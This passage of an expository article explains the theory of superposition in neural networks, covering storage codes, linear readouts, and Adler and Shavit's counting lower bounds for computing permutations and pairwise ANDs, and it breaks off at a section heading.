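# Lower bounds on the number of neurons needed to compute many features in superposition

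## Storing features and computing with them

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces are the activities of its neurons, and the number of neurons is the layer's width, $n$. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. Most of the theory here uses the ReLU, which keeps a positive total and turns a negative one into 0. For example, a neuron with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights 1 and 1, and bias −1 computes the logical AND of its inputs. Its total is 1 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise 0 or −1, so its activity after the ReLU is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

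A feature is a recognisable property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains wheels". In most theorems on this subject, a feature has the value 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not. People who try to understand trained networks from the inside would like each neuron to stand for one feature, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reported that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. They proposed that networks use superposition, which means holding more features than there are neurons by giving the features overlapping patterns of activity. Superposition relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input. For example, a sentence could be about any of a million things, but it is only about a handful of them. Below, $m$ is the number of features and $v$ is the most that may be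 active at once.

A network can store features in superposition with very few neurons, since the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But the network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. Since 2024, a small body of theoretical work has shown that this computation needs far more neurons than storage does, and for some tasks there is a proof that this is true of any network design.

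### Three features on two neurons

The smallest useful example has three features and two dimensions. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) place three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart. Each arrow is the activity pattern of one feature, and the assignment of patterns to features is called the code. When several features are active, their patterns add up to form the stored vector. To check whether feature 1 is active, we multiply the stored vector by feature 1's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and sum the products. This is a readout, a map that recovers feature values from a layer's activity. Any two different arrows have an overlap (the same multiply-and-sum, applied to the pair) of −1/2, so every active feature also adds an unwanted contribution, called interference, to the readouts of the other two.

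| Active features | Readout of 1 | Readout of 2 | Readout of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a readout above 1/4 counts as "active", the code is correct for every input with at most two active features, despite the interference. It fails when all three are active, and no readout could fix this, because the three arrows cancel and the stored vector is the same as when no features are active. Claims about storage therefore need to specify $v$, since this code works for $v = 2$ but not for $v = 3$.

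Tiny networks, at least, do learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

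These examples count only the coordinates of the stored vector and allow them to be negative, although a ReLU neuron cannot output a negative number. Results on storage usually count this way, while results on computing count the neurons in every layer.

The results also use a shorthand for growth. A quantity is $O(m)$ if it grows at most in proportion to $m$ once $m$ is large, so $3m + 50$ is $O(m)$. It is $\Omega(m)$ if it grows at least in proportion to $m$, as $m^2/10$ does. An upper bound on the number of neurons is normally written with $O$ and proved by giving a construction, while a lower bound is written with $\Omega$ and proved by ruling out every construction that uses fewer. $\tilde O$ also ignores logarithmic factors, so $\sqrt m\,(\log m)^2$ is $\tilde O(\sqrt m)$. These factors can be large. For a million features, $\sqrt m$ is 1,000 and $(\log_2 m)^2$ is about 397, so including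 the logarithmic factor raises the count from 1,000 neurons to nearly 400,000.

### A million features in 884 dimensions

In $n$ dimensions there is room for only $n$ arrows at exact right angles. Allow them to be slightly off, and there is room for enormously more. The easiest way to see it is to choose the code by coin flips. Every feature gets a pattern of $n$ coordinates, each $+1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$ at random. A pattern's overlap with itself is then exactly 1. The overlap of two different patterns is the average of $n$ random signs, which is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, and the chance of a much larger value falls off very fast. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, gives

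$$\Pr\left[\,|\text{overlap}| \ge t\,\right] \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{n t^2}{2}\right).$$

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use this inequality and then apply a union bound, which says that the chance of at least one failure is no larger than the sum of the chances of each. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the chance that any pair at all overlaps by $t$ or more is below

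$$m^2 \exp\left(-\frac{n t^2}{2}\right).$$

Once this number drops below 1, some outcome of the coin flips must produce a code with no bad pair. That happens at $n = 4\ln m / t^2$. For overlaps below 1/4, the formula gives $64 \ln m$, or about 884 dimensions for a million features. This guarantees that a good code exists, but making a random draw succeed 99 times in 100 takes about 147 more dimensions.

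The required width grows with the logarithm of the number of features. For $10^{12}$ features, a million times as many, the width is about 1,768, so squaring the number of features only doubles the width. Every 44 or so extra dimensions double the number of features the code can hold.

When people cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 in connection with neural networks, they usually have this argument in mind. The lemma states that $m$ points in a space of any dimension fit into $O(\log m)$ dimensions with their distances nearly intact, and a random projection suffices. The logarithm is also close to the best possible. Garg and colleagues cite a 2003 theorem by Noga Alon, which implies that $m$ patterns with overlaps below a fixed $t$ need a dimension that grows at least like $\log m$.

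When two features are active, overlaps below 1/4 are enough for correct readouts, although the triangle showed that small pairwise overlaps do not guarantee them in general. The readout of an active feature is 1 plus the interference from the other active feature, so it is above 3/4. The readout of an inactive feature is only the interference from the two active features, so it is below 1/2. Any threshold between 1/2 and 3/4 therefore separates active from inactive features, for all million features and all half a trillion possible pairs. Interference is typically much smaller than in this worst case. In one readout of a random code it is of order $\sqrt{v/n}$ (*The Ball and the Box*, 2026), which is roughly 0.05 for two active features and 884 dimensions, a tenth of what the threshold tolerates.

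Any code must store different sets of active features as different vectors, or the sets could not be told apart. If there are $N$ possible active sets, the vector therefore needs at least $\log_2 N$ bits. With two active features among a million, there are about $5 \times 10^{11}$ sets, so the minimum is about 39 bits. For two among $10^{12}$, the minimum doubles to about 79 bits, and the length of the random code also doubles. For ten among a million, the minimum is about 178 bits.

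The number of dimensions needed to store a given number of bits depends on the precision of each coordinate. Shi and colleagues point out that with unlimited precision, a single real number has enough decimal places to record any active set, so a finite dimension imposes no limit. In the random sign code with exactly two active features, each coordinate takes one of three values, so a vector needs at least 25 coordinates to carry 39 bits. Part of the large gap between 25 and 884 comes from reading every feature with one simple weighted sum, and part comes from slack in the proof (for two active features, overlaps below 1/3 are enough, and they need only about 497 dimensions).

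This code closely resembles the Bloom filter, a compact record of which items belong to a set, which Burton Bloom described in 1970. In terms of neurons, each feature is assigned a random subset of them, and an active feature sets all of its neurons to 1. A neuron stays at 1 however many active features share it. To read a feature, one checks whether all its neurons are at 1. This check never misses an active feature, but it gives a false positive when the active features together cover all of an inactive feature's neurons.

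The same kind of counting as before shows how many neurons are enough. Let each feature own each neuron with probability 1/3. A neuron exposes an inactive feature if that feature owns it and neither of the two active features does, which has probability $\frac13 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac23 = \frac{4}{27}$. The chance that none of $n$ neurons exposes the feature is $(23/27)^n$. There are about $m^3/2$ ways to choose one inactive and two active features, and for a million features the union bound drops below 1 at 255 neurons. The number of neurons again grows logarithmically with the number of features. Each neuron holds a single bit and is never negative, so a ReLU layer could hold this vector unchanged.

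### What one linear readout can recover

Both schemes read features with a weighted sum and a threshold, a natural restriction for neural networks. Elhage and colleagues argued that when a layer represents a feature as a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step, since a neuron only computes a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinearity. The choice of readout affects how much a layer can hold, even in one dimension. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single coordinate. Feature 1 adds $+1$ and feature 2 adds $-1$, and each is active independently with probability $p$. A pair of ReLU readouts, one for the positive part and one for the negative, errs only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. The best linear readout accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

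Garg and colleagues worked out what linearity costs in general. They separated two claims that people had tended to run together. One is that the stored vector is a sum of patterns, one per active feature. The other is that a weighted sum can recover each feature from that vector. For the second they asked for one fixed linear map, with every readout within $\epsilon$ of the true value on every possible combination of at most $v$ active features (in the main theorem a feature may take any value between −1 and 1). The width this needs is at most

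$$O_\epsilon\left(v^2 \log m\right) \quad\text{and at least}\quad \Omega_\epsilon\left(\frac{v^2}{\log v}\,\log\frac{m}{v}\right),$$

where the subscript means that the constants depend on $\epsilon$. The two nearly meet, and both are close to quadratic in the number of active features.

The upper bound comes from the same coin-flip code. If every overlap is below $\epsilon/v$, then $v$ active features together cause less than $\epsilon$ of interference. Substituting $t = \epsilon/v$ into the earlier formula gives the $v^2$ in the bound.

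The lower bound depends on how strongly each readout responds to the *other* features' patterns. It is not enough to show that some patterns must point in similar directions when there are too many of them for the number of dimensions, because a readout's weights need not equal the pattern it detects. Garg and colleagues constructed a code in which all the feature patterns point in almost the same direction and linear readouts still work. They therefore used an $m \times m$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the response of readout $i$ to feature $j$. Correct readouts need diagonal entries near 1. The matrix has at most $n$ linearly independent rows, since everything passes through $n$ coordinates. By Alon's theorem, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have many linearly independent rows, so if $n$ is too small, some off-diagonal entry exceeds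 $\epsilon/v$.

One bad entry causes little error, so the proof must show that some row contains many. The same theorem applies to every selection of $m/(4v+1)$ features, so each selection contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a classical result on how many edges a graph can have without containing a large fully connected group, then gives a lower bound on the total number of interfering pairs. This bound implies that some readout responds by more than $\epsilon/v$ to at least $2v$ other features. At least $v$ of those features produce responses of the same sign. When exactly $v$ such features are active, the readout is off by more than $\epsilon$, so the map fails.

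Garg and colleagues proved that the same lower bound holds when features are yes-or-no and the network only needs values on the right side of a threshold. They also proved that a bias and an increasing activation function such as the ReLU do not help asymptotically. Compressed sensing results from 2006 show that $O(v \log(m/v))$ dimensions are enough if the readout uses an optimisation procedure to find the list of feature values with the smallest total magnitude that reproduces the stored vector. The number of dimensions is then linear in $v$, apart from the logarithmic factor, but a single layer of neurons does not perform this optimisation.

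Requiring correct readouts for *every* combination of active features matters just as much as requiring the readouts to be linear. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) fixed the set of active features in advance and required correct linear readouts only with high probability over the choice of code. In that setting, $O(v \log m)$ dimensions suffice. Vompa argues that this setting is typical for networks, since a network handles one input at a time.

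The coin-flip code shows where the extra factor of $v$ comes from. For one active set, the interference in a readout is a sum of $v$ independent overlaps, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that it reaches 1/2 is at most $2\exp(-n/8v)$. Suppose ten of a million features are active, and all million readouts must be right with 99% probability. About 1,530 dimensions are enough for one active set chosen without regard to the code, about 3,740 for a trillion such sets (a generous allowance for the inputs a network might receive), and about 11,400 for all the roughly $10^{53}$ sets of ten. Covering every set makes the dimension grow quadratically in $v$, because the number of sets grows like $m^v$ and its logarithm contributes another factor of $v$. Vompa's guarantee seems the better guide to what a network needs on ordinary inputs, but Garg's is the one to use if an adversary may choose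 the input or if the claim is that a readout never fails.

Storage still requires little width when few features are active. For $v = 2$, the quadratic factor is only 4, and a linear readout of every combination needs $O(\log m)$ width. Most theorems on computing in superposition are about small fixed $v$, so the much larger widths in them must have another cause.

### From storing to computing

The storage argument counts the 884 coordinates of the stored vector but not the million readouts, each of which is a list of 884 weights. That is reasonable if an outside observer applies whichever readout is of interest. But if the network's next layer also has only 884 neurons, it can evaluate only 884 weighted sums, so it can't apply all the readouts. Garg and colleagues make this point at the end of their paper, observing that a layer must be doing something other than extracting features one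 by one. A layer that computes in superposition has to turn one packed vector into another that holds *new* features, without representing the features separately in between.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave a small example of computation in superposition. They trained a network to output the absolute values of its sparse inputs, which outnumbered its hidden neurons, and it did so by sharing neurons among the inputs. They also suggested that real networks are in some sense noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks, but they did not work out how much larger.

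In January 2024, Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni turned that into a mathematical question by asking how narrow a single layer can be if every pairwise AND of $m$ features must be readable from it. Their online post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, which they described as a rough write-up of private notes, gives the example of a vision model that might detect a car by combining "wheels at the bottom" AND "windows at the top". ANDs are a good test case because any yes-or-no function is a weighted sum of them. For instance, "exactly one of $a$ and $b$" is $a + b - 2(a \text{ AND } b)$. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. The post gave a random construction that needs far fewer. But if the inputs are themselves in superposition, there may be exponentially many of them, and the construction could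 then compute only a selection of the ANDs. The post left open whether another construction could do better.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues developed part of the post into a paper, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (August 2024). They distinguished representational superposition, which only carries features through a bottleneck, from computation in superposition, where superposition helps to do the task. Their results were still constructions, which give upper bounds on the width.

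Micah Adler and Nir Shavit gave the first lower bounds in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (September 2024, revised February 2026). For the tasks they considered, the network's width has to grow at least like $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$, where $m'$ is the number of features the network computes, while storing those features takes $O(\log m')$ dimensions.

They considered two tasks. The pairwise-AND task starts from a list of $m'$ pairs of input features, which can be any selection from the $m(m-1)/2$ possible pairs of $m$ features. For each pair, in the order listed, the network must produce an output feature that is active exactly when both members are. For example, with five input features and the list (1, 2), (1, 3), (4, 5), if only features 1 and 3 are active, the second output should be active and the other two should be 0. The feature influence of an input feature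 is the number of outputs it can affect. In this list, feature 1 has influence 2 and the others have influence 1.

In the permutation task, the $m$ input features must reappear as $m$ output features in a prescribed new order. For example, if the order sends feature 1 to position 3, output 3 is active exactly when input 1 is. The task involves no logic, and every feature has influence 1.

In both tasks, a particular list or order is one instance, and all the instances together form a family. The lower bounds apply to an architecture that must be able to perform any instance in the family, depending on how its weights and biases are set. The string of bits that specifies those weights and biases is the network's parameter description. A bound on single instances would have to be weaker, because some instances are trivial, such as the order that leaves every feature where it was.

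With one neuron per feature, putting the features in any other order is nearly as easy as keeping their original order, since the layer only has to connect each input to its new output. In superposition, all $m$ features share the same $n$ coordinates, so the layer can't reconnect each feature separately and has to move each one to its new place by acting on the shared vector.

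## Rearranging features, and the counting argument

The permutation task on $m$ features has $m!$ possible orders, where $m!$ (the factorial of $m$) is the product $1 \cdot 2 \cdots m$. Two networks with the same architecture, weights and biases do the same thing, so each order needs its own parameter description. There are so many orders that most of these descriptions must be long. Adler and Shavit make this argument precise in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* and start from it to derive their lower bound on the number of neurons.

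### One procedure and many parameter strings

Adler and Shavit proved the bound for a much larger class of machines than neural networks. What they call a parameter-driven algorithm is one fixed procedure $T$ that receives a string of bits and an input $u$. Each instance $F$ of the family has its own string $P(F)$, and with that string the procedure must behave exactly like $F$:

$$T(P(F), u) = F(u) \quad\text{for every input } u.$$

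The algorithm's designer knows the family in advance and can choose $T$ and $P$ to suit it. Running time and memory are unlimited, so $T$ can contain huge tables, provided they are the same for every instance.

In a neural network, $T$ is everything that stays the same across instances: the number of layers, the width, the activation function, the code used for the inputs and the rule for reading the outputs. $P(F)$ is the list of weights and biases, written in bits. If some weights also stay fixed across instances, they belong to $T$, and the bound applies only to the weights that change.

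For the permutation task, the proof uses only the $m$ inputs with exactly one active feature. When only feature $i$ is active, $F$ returns the position to which the order sends feature $i$. A network for the full task must give the correct output on these inputs as well as on those with several active features, so a lower bound for the $m$ inputs alone also holds for the full task. This is why $v$ does not appear in the bound.

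### Alice, Bob and three features

Three features can be put in six orders. The triangle code, with its three arrows 120° apart, happens to make all six easy to produce, because each rearrangement is a rotation or reflection of the plane, which a layer can perform by multiplying the stored vector by a 2 × 2 matrix.

| Features 1, 2, 3 go to positions | What the layer does to the plane | String of fixed length | String of varying length |
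|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | nothing | 000 | (empty) |
| 2, 3, 1 | turns it by 120° | 001 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | turns it by 240° | 010 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | mirrors it in the line of arrow 1 | 011 | 00 |
| 3, 2, 1 | mirrors it in the line of arrow 2 | 100 | 01 |
| 2, 1, 3 | mirrors it in the line of arrow 3 | 101 | 10 |

Adler and Shavit's proof uses two imaginary people, Alice and Bob, to answer questions such as whether a better design could use two bits instead of three. Both know $T$ and $P$, and they have agreed on a numbering of the six orders. Someone gives Alice a number from 1 to 6, and she sends Bob only the parameter string for the order with that number.

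Bob now runs $T$ with this string on feature 1 alone, then feature 2 alone, then feature 3 alone. He works out the order from the positions at which the features reappear, and the order tells him Alice's number. Since this works for all six numbers, Alice must have at least six different strings to send. There are $2^L$ strings of $L$ bits, so $L$ must be at least $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$. Since $L$ is a whole number, Alice needs at least 3 bits.

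Bob doesn't need to know how $T$ computes its output from its input, so the argument applies to a network with any number of layers, and to a machine that is not a network.

### A million features

For a family $\mathcal F$ with $|\mathcal F|$ distinct instances, the same protocol gives a minimum of $\log_2 |\mathcal F|$ bits. The permutation task has $m!$ instances, and Stirling's formula, the standard approximation for factorials, gives

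$$\log_2 m! \approx m\,(\log_2 m - 1.44).$$

For a million features this is about 18.5 million bits (2.3 megabytes), or 18.5 bits per feature. The number of bits per feature grows slowly with $m$, and the parameter description has length $\Omega(m \log m)$.

Storing features requires much less information than rearranging them because there are far fewer possibilities to distinguish. If two of a million features are active, the vector only has to identify that pair, which takes about 39 bits, and it can hold a different pair on the next input. To rearrange the features, the parameters must encode in advance where each of the million will go.

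As a bound on bits for an unrestricted $T$, this is as good as it can get. A plain list with the destination of every feature takes 20 bits per feature, or 20 million bits, which is already within about 8% of the minimum. A more economical $T$ could number all the orders and receive only the number, which meets the minimum exactly after rounding up to a whole bit. So anyone who wants a higher bound has to use some fact about how neural networks compute. (The constructions for narrow ReLU networks, a later topic, come within a logarithmic factor of the corresponding bound on neurons.)

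Adler and Shavit point out that the proof does not use superposition, so the bound on the parameter description holds whether or not the inputs or outputs are in superposition. A network with one neuron for each feature also needs 18.5 million bits to specify which million of its $10^{12}$ possible connections it should use. Superposition matters only for the question of how few neurons can hold those bits.

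### What "almost all" means

The published theorem states that $|P(F)| \ge \log_2|\mathcal F|$ for almost all $F$ in the family, where $|P(F)|$ is the length of the string. If all strings have the same length, the bound holds for every $F$, because that length must be at least $\log_2|\mathcal F|$. This applies to a network with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed number of bits per parameter.

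The statement is slightly too strong if the lengths may vary. In the last column of the table, all six orders have strings of at most two bits, although $\log_2 6$ is about 2.58. Larger families have the same problem. In a family of $2^k$ instances, all but one could have a string shorter than $\log_2|\mathcal F|$, because there are $2^k - 1$ strings with fewer than $k$ bits (counting the empty one). The length of a string also carries a little information, which the published proof does not account for.

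The repair weakens the bound only slightly and leaves the $\Omega(m \log m)$ unchanged. Let $k$ be $\log_2|\mathcal F|$ rounded down to a whole number. Fewer than $2^{k-c}$ strings are shorter than $k - c$ bits, and no two instances can share a string, so all but a fraction $2^{-c}$ of the instances need at least $k - c$ bits. With $c = 20$ and a million features, fewer than one ordering in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the full 18.5 million.

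Exceptional orders do exist, because a designer can build any single order, however scrambled, into $T$ and assign it the empty string. Adler and Shavit compare this to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A very short program can output a million zeros, but the same kind of count shows that most million-bit strings have no such program.

### When the network makes mistakes

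Real networks make errors, so a bound that assumes perfect output would be of limited interest. Suppose $T$ makes random errors because it uses random numbers, but gives the right answer to each input with a probability above 1/2. Bob can run it many times on the same input and take the most frequent answer. If each run is correct with 60% probability, about 920 runs per input are enough to get all million inputs right with 99% probability. Alice doesn't have to send any more bits for these extra runs, so the lower bound is unchanged.

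Permanent errors cause more trouble. Suppose that once Alice has set the parameters, the network may always give a wrong answer on some fraction $\epsilon$ of the inputs. The plain count then fails, because different orders can share a parameter string. For example, two orders that differ only in a swap of features 1 and 2 disagree on two inputs out of a million. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the network may make 100,000 mistakes, so the same parameters can serve both orders. In the extreme case that Adler and Shavit describe, the functions in a family differ only on one input, and an algorithm with no parameters computes all of them correctly on every other input.

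Their solution is to restrict the count to instances that are too different to confuse. They call a subset $\mathcal F'$ of the family $\beta$-robust if any two of its members give different outputs on more than a fraction $\beta$ of the inputs. If $\beta$ is at least $2\epsilon$, the protocol works again for the members of $\mathcal F'$:

1. Alice sends the string for some $F$ in $\mathcal F'$.
2. Bob runs $T$ on all the inputs and writes down the results, which match $F$ on at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon$ of them.
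3. Bob picks the member of $\mathcal F'$ that agrees with his results most often.

Bob always picks the right one. If his results also matched a second member $G$ on a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the inputs, then $F$ and $G$ could differ only where at least one of them differs from his results, which is at most a fraction $2\epsilon$ of the inputs. But $\mathcal F'$ contains no pair that close together. Error-correcting codes work the same way, in that the sender uses only messages that remain distinguishable after some damage. Almost all members of $\mathcal F'$ therefore need at least $\log_2|\mathcal F'|$ bits, with the same small correction for strings of varying length.

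It remains to find a large robust set of orders. Adler and Shavit build one greedily. Pick any order, cross out every order too close to it, pick another from those that are left, and continue until none remain. Write $d = 2\epsilon m$ for the number of differences that counts as too close. An order that differs from the chosen one on at most $d$ inputs keeps the other $m - d$ features where they were. There are $\binom{m}{d}$ ways to choose $d$ features that may move, and $d!$ ways to arrange them among their positions, so each pick crosses out at most

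$$\binom{m}{d}\, d! = \frac{m!}{(m-d)!}$$

orders. Starting from $m!$ orders, the process therefore lasts for at least $(m-d)!$ picks, and the minimum length is

$$\log_2\big[\,((1-2\epsilon)\,m)!\,\big].$$

For a million features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is the logarithm of 800,000 factorial, or about 14.5 million bits. It still grows as $\Omega(m \log m)$ for any fixed $\epsilon$ below 1/2.

A small case suggests that the greedy count underestimates how large a robust set can be. With five features and one permitted mistake ($\epsilon = 0.2$), each pick crosses out at most 20 of the 120 orders, which guarantees a robust set of only six. But the orders reachable by an even number of swaps form a robust set of 60, because any two of them differ on at least three inputs.

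### A sharper count for permutations

A more direct argument, added here to Adler and Shavit's proof, gives a better bound for this task. Each parameter string makes $T$ compute one function, possibly a flawed one. The string is good enough for an order if that function matches the order on at least $(1-\epsilon)m$ inputs. There are $\binom{m}{\epsilon m}$ ways to choose the $\epsilon m$ inputs where a mismatch is possible, and at most $(\epsilon m)!$ ways to place the features involved. So one string is good enough for at most $m!/((1-\epsilon)m)!$ orders, and covering all $m!$ orders requires at least $((1-\epsilon)m)!$ strings. This improves the factor $1 - 2\epsilon$ in the published bound to $1 - \epsilon$.

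The new figure is close to the number of bits actually needed, because an algorithm that may make $\epsilon m$ mistakes can store the destinations of only the first $(1-\epsilon)m$ features. The table compares the three figures for a million features, in millions of bits.

| Share of inputs with a wrong answer | Adler and Shavit's minimum | Minimum from the direct count | Enough for an unrestricted $T$ |
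|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| 10% | 14.5 | 16.5 | 17.0 |
| 25% | 8.7 | 13.6 | 14.4 |
| 50% | (does not apply) | 8.7 | 9.7 |

The direct count also applies to nearly all orders, up to the usual few bits. Adler and Shavit's theorem with errors applies to nearly all members of the robust set, which is a tiny share of all the orders. But their method is more general. It only requires finding many instances that differ widely from each other, and they also use it for the pairwise-AND task.

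Both versions give every feature the same weight, but in real data some features are far more common than others. If 1,000 of the million features accounted for 90% of the inputs, a network could be right 90% of the time by placing only those 1,000 correctly, which takes about 20,000 bits. So we can't apply the figure of 14.5 million bits (or 16.5 million) to a network that is right on 90% of ordinary data without knowing how evenly the features occur.

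### Why the readout has to stay the same

The protocol also requires Bob to recognise the outputs. If they are in superposition, he must know which activity pattern stands for which output feature before Alice sends anything. The definition of a parameter-driven algorithm includes this condition, since $T$ must return $F(u)$ itself in one fixed format. The following example, which is also an addition to the published proof, shows why this condition matters.

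Take any code that stores $m$ features, and let $r_i$ be the readout that recovers feature $i$ from the stored vector $x$. Suppose the task is to send each feature $i$ to position $\pi(i)$. Let the network do nothing, so that its output is again $x$. Now define a new set of readouts for the output by

$$s_{\pi(i)} = r_i.$$

The readout for position $\pi(i)$ is the old readout for feature $i$, so it shows exactly whether feature $i$ is active, as the task requires. This works for every permutation $\pi$ and every input on which the original code works. If the readout may change with the instance, a network with no adjustable parameters "computes" all $m!$ permutations in the same $O(\log m)$ dimensions needed for storage.

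In the triangle example, the layer can send features 1, 2 and 3 to positions 2, 3 and 1 by turning the plane by 120° and leaving the readout arrows where they are. Or it can leave the plane alone while someone turns the readout arrows by 120° in the opposite direction. The readings are the same in both cases, but in the second case the person turning the arrows, rather than the layer, has rearranged the features.

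The 18.5 million bits are still needed, but they are now in the list that assigns readouts to positions. If that list depends on the order, Alice must also send it to Bob before he can decode the output. In general, the network's parameters and anything else that changes with the instance must together contain at least $\log_2 m!$ bits. This includes the input code if it depends on the order, because Bob has to prepare the inputs himself. If someone could choose the input patterns to suit each order, a network that does nothing would again be enough.

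The fixed code can be random, as long as the same random draw is used for every order. Drawing a new code for each order would barely change the bound if a short seed determined the draw. With a 64-bit seed, Alice has to send 64 more bits, so the minimum for the network's own parameters falls by at most 64 bits out of 18.5 million. The bound becomes negligible only when the choice of readout can carry about as much information as the order itself.

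The condition also limits what the result implies about a middle layer of a trained network. Training adjusts the next layer's weights too, and if those weights can compensate for a rearrangement, the earlier layer needs nothing extra to handle it. The bound applies to a single layer if whatever uses its output is fixed for some other reason. Otherwise, it applies to the layer and whatever uses its output, taken together.

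### Why the activation function does not matter

Bob never looks inside $T$, so the argument works for any activation function, not just ReLU. Another common way to prove lower bounds for neural networks uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a network can label yes or no in every possible combination as its weights vary. Such bounds have the advantage of allowing real-valued weights of unlimited precision, but they depend heavily on the activation function.

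A textbook example uses the sine function and a single weight $w$. The inputs are the numbers $2, 4, 8, \dots, 2^m$, and the network answers "yes" when $\sin(w x)$ is negative. Suppose $w/\pi$ is written as a binary fraction between 0 and 1, with an extra 1 at the end to keep the sine from being zero. Multiplying it by $2^i$ moves the first $i$ binary digits in front of the point, and the sine is negative exactly when the last of these digits is 1. The answer to input $2^i$ is therefore the $i$-th digit of $w/\pi$, so a suitable $w$ produces any list of $m$ answers. This means the VC dimension is infinite even with one weight, so it cannot give a lower bound on the number of neurons. Counting bits does give the right bound, because the weight needs at least $m$ binary digits.

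*Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (Cheng, Wang and Wang, 2026) takes this idea much further. It constructs a network with only $d + 1$ hidden neurons that approximates any continuous function of $d$ variables on the unit cube to any desired accuracy. The network's activation function extracts digits from whole numbers, and one enormous whole number, used as a bias, stores nearly all the information about the target function. In the paper's numerical checks, with two and three variables, this number had up to about $10^7$ bits, roughly the scale of the million-feature permutation.

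But the number of bits still has a lower bound, whatever the activation function. Cheng and colleagues considered functions with bounded size and rate of change. To approximate all of them within an error $\delta$, a network of fixed architecture needs $\Omega(\delta^{-d})$ bits of parameters in the worst case. The proof again counts how many functions the parameters must distinguish.

No lower bound based on width alone can hold for every smooth, steadily increasing activation function. *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 1999 construction by Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus of one such function, much like the S-shaped ones in ordinary use, that lets two hidden layers of fixed width approximate any continuous function. *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* (2026) notes that ruling out this behaviour for the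 standard activation functions requires mathematics specific to them. Measuring network size in bits rules it out automatically, because the measure includes the precision of the weights.

The permutation argument alone gives a number of bits, and a network with unlimited precision could store all 18.5 million of them in one weight. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes Adler and Shavit's result as a bound on the parameter description. It becomes a bound on neurons only under an assumption about how many parameters the network has and how many bits each one takes on average.

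## Computing a chosen list of pairwise ANDs

In the pairwise-AND task, the network has to compute $m'$ new features, not just rearrange existing ones as in a permutation. Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that this takes $\Omega(m' \log m')$ bits of parameters, a lower bound that grows at the same rate as the one for permutations. Their proof finds a permutation task inside the AND task.

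### One list in many orders

Take the earlier list of three pairs from five features, (1, 2), (1, 3), (4, 5). There are six orders in which a network might have to output these three ANDs. To find out which order it uses, we only need to try three inputs, each of which switches on both members of one listed pair and nothing else. If only features 1 and 3 are active, the AND of 1 and 3 is active and every other AND is 0, because every other pair has at least one inactive member. Each test input therefore switches on exactly one output, and the position of that output shows where the order puts the pair. Three of the six orders give these results:

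| Order of the list | Only 1 and 2 active | Only 1 and 3 active | Only 4 and 5 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (1, 3), (4, 5) | output 1 | output 2 | output 3 |
| (1, 3), (4, 5), (1, 2) | output 3 | output 1 | output 2 |
| (4, 5), (1, 3), (1, 2) | output 3 | output 2 | output 1 |

The same argument applies to any fixed set of $m'$ pairs, with $m'$ test inputs and $m'!$ orders. On the test inputs, the network acts as a permutation of $m'$ items, so the permutation bounds hold with $m'$ in place of $m$. The network needs $\Omega(m' \log m')$ bits for any fixed error rate $\epsilon$ below 1/2 on the test inputs. Computing a million ANDs without errors again requires at least 18.5 million bits.

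### The network that always answers 0

The error rate in this theorem refers only to the $m'$ test inputs. The bound would be false for short lists if errors were measured over all inputs with two active features, although that would be more natural. Suppose the list contains a million pairs drawn from two million features. There are about $2 \times 10^{12}$ possible pairs, and only those in the list switch on an output. A network that always outputs 0 needs no adjustable parameters, and it is right on all but one in two million of the two-feature inputs. Adler and Shavit chose their test inputs to exclude this network, which gets every one of them wrong.

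In their restatement of the theorem, Shi and colleagues stress that the error rate applies only to the chosen inputs. A network that is right on 90% of all two-feature inputs may therefore not be covered, because its mistakes could include every input on which an output should be active. To apply the bound to such a network, we must assume that as many errors as possible fall on the chosen inputs. Let $N = m(m-1)/2$ be the number of possible pairs. An error rate of $\delta$ over all $N$ two-feature inputs could mean an error rate as high as $\delta N/m'$ on the chosen inputs. To guarantee a rate of at most 10% on those inputs, a network that computes a million ANDs of 2,001 features must keep its overall error rate below 5%. With two million features and the same million ANDs, the overall rate must be below one in 20 million.

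### Wiring or logic

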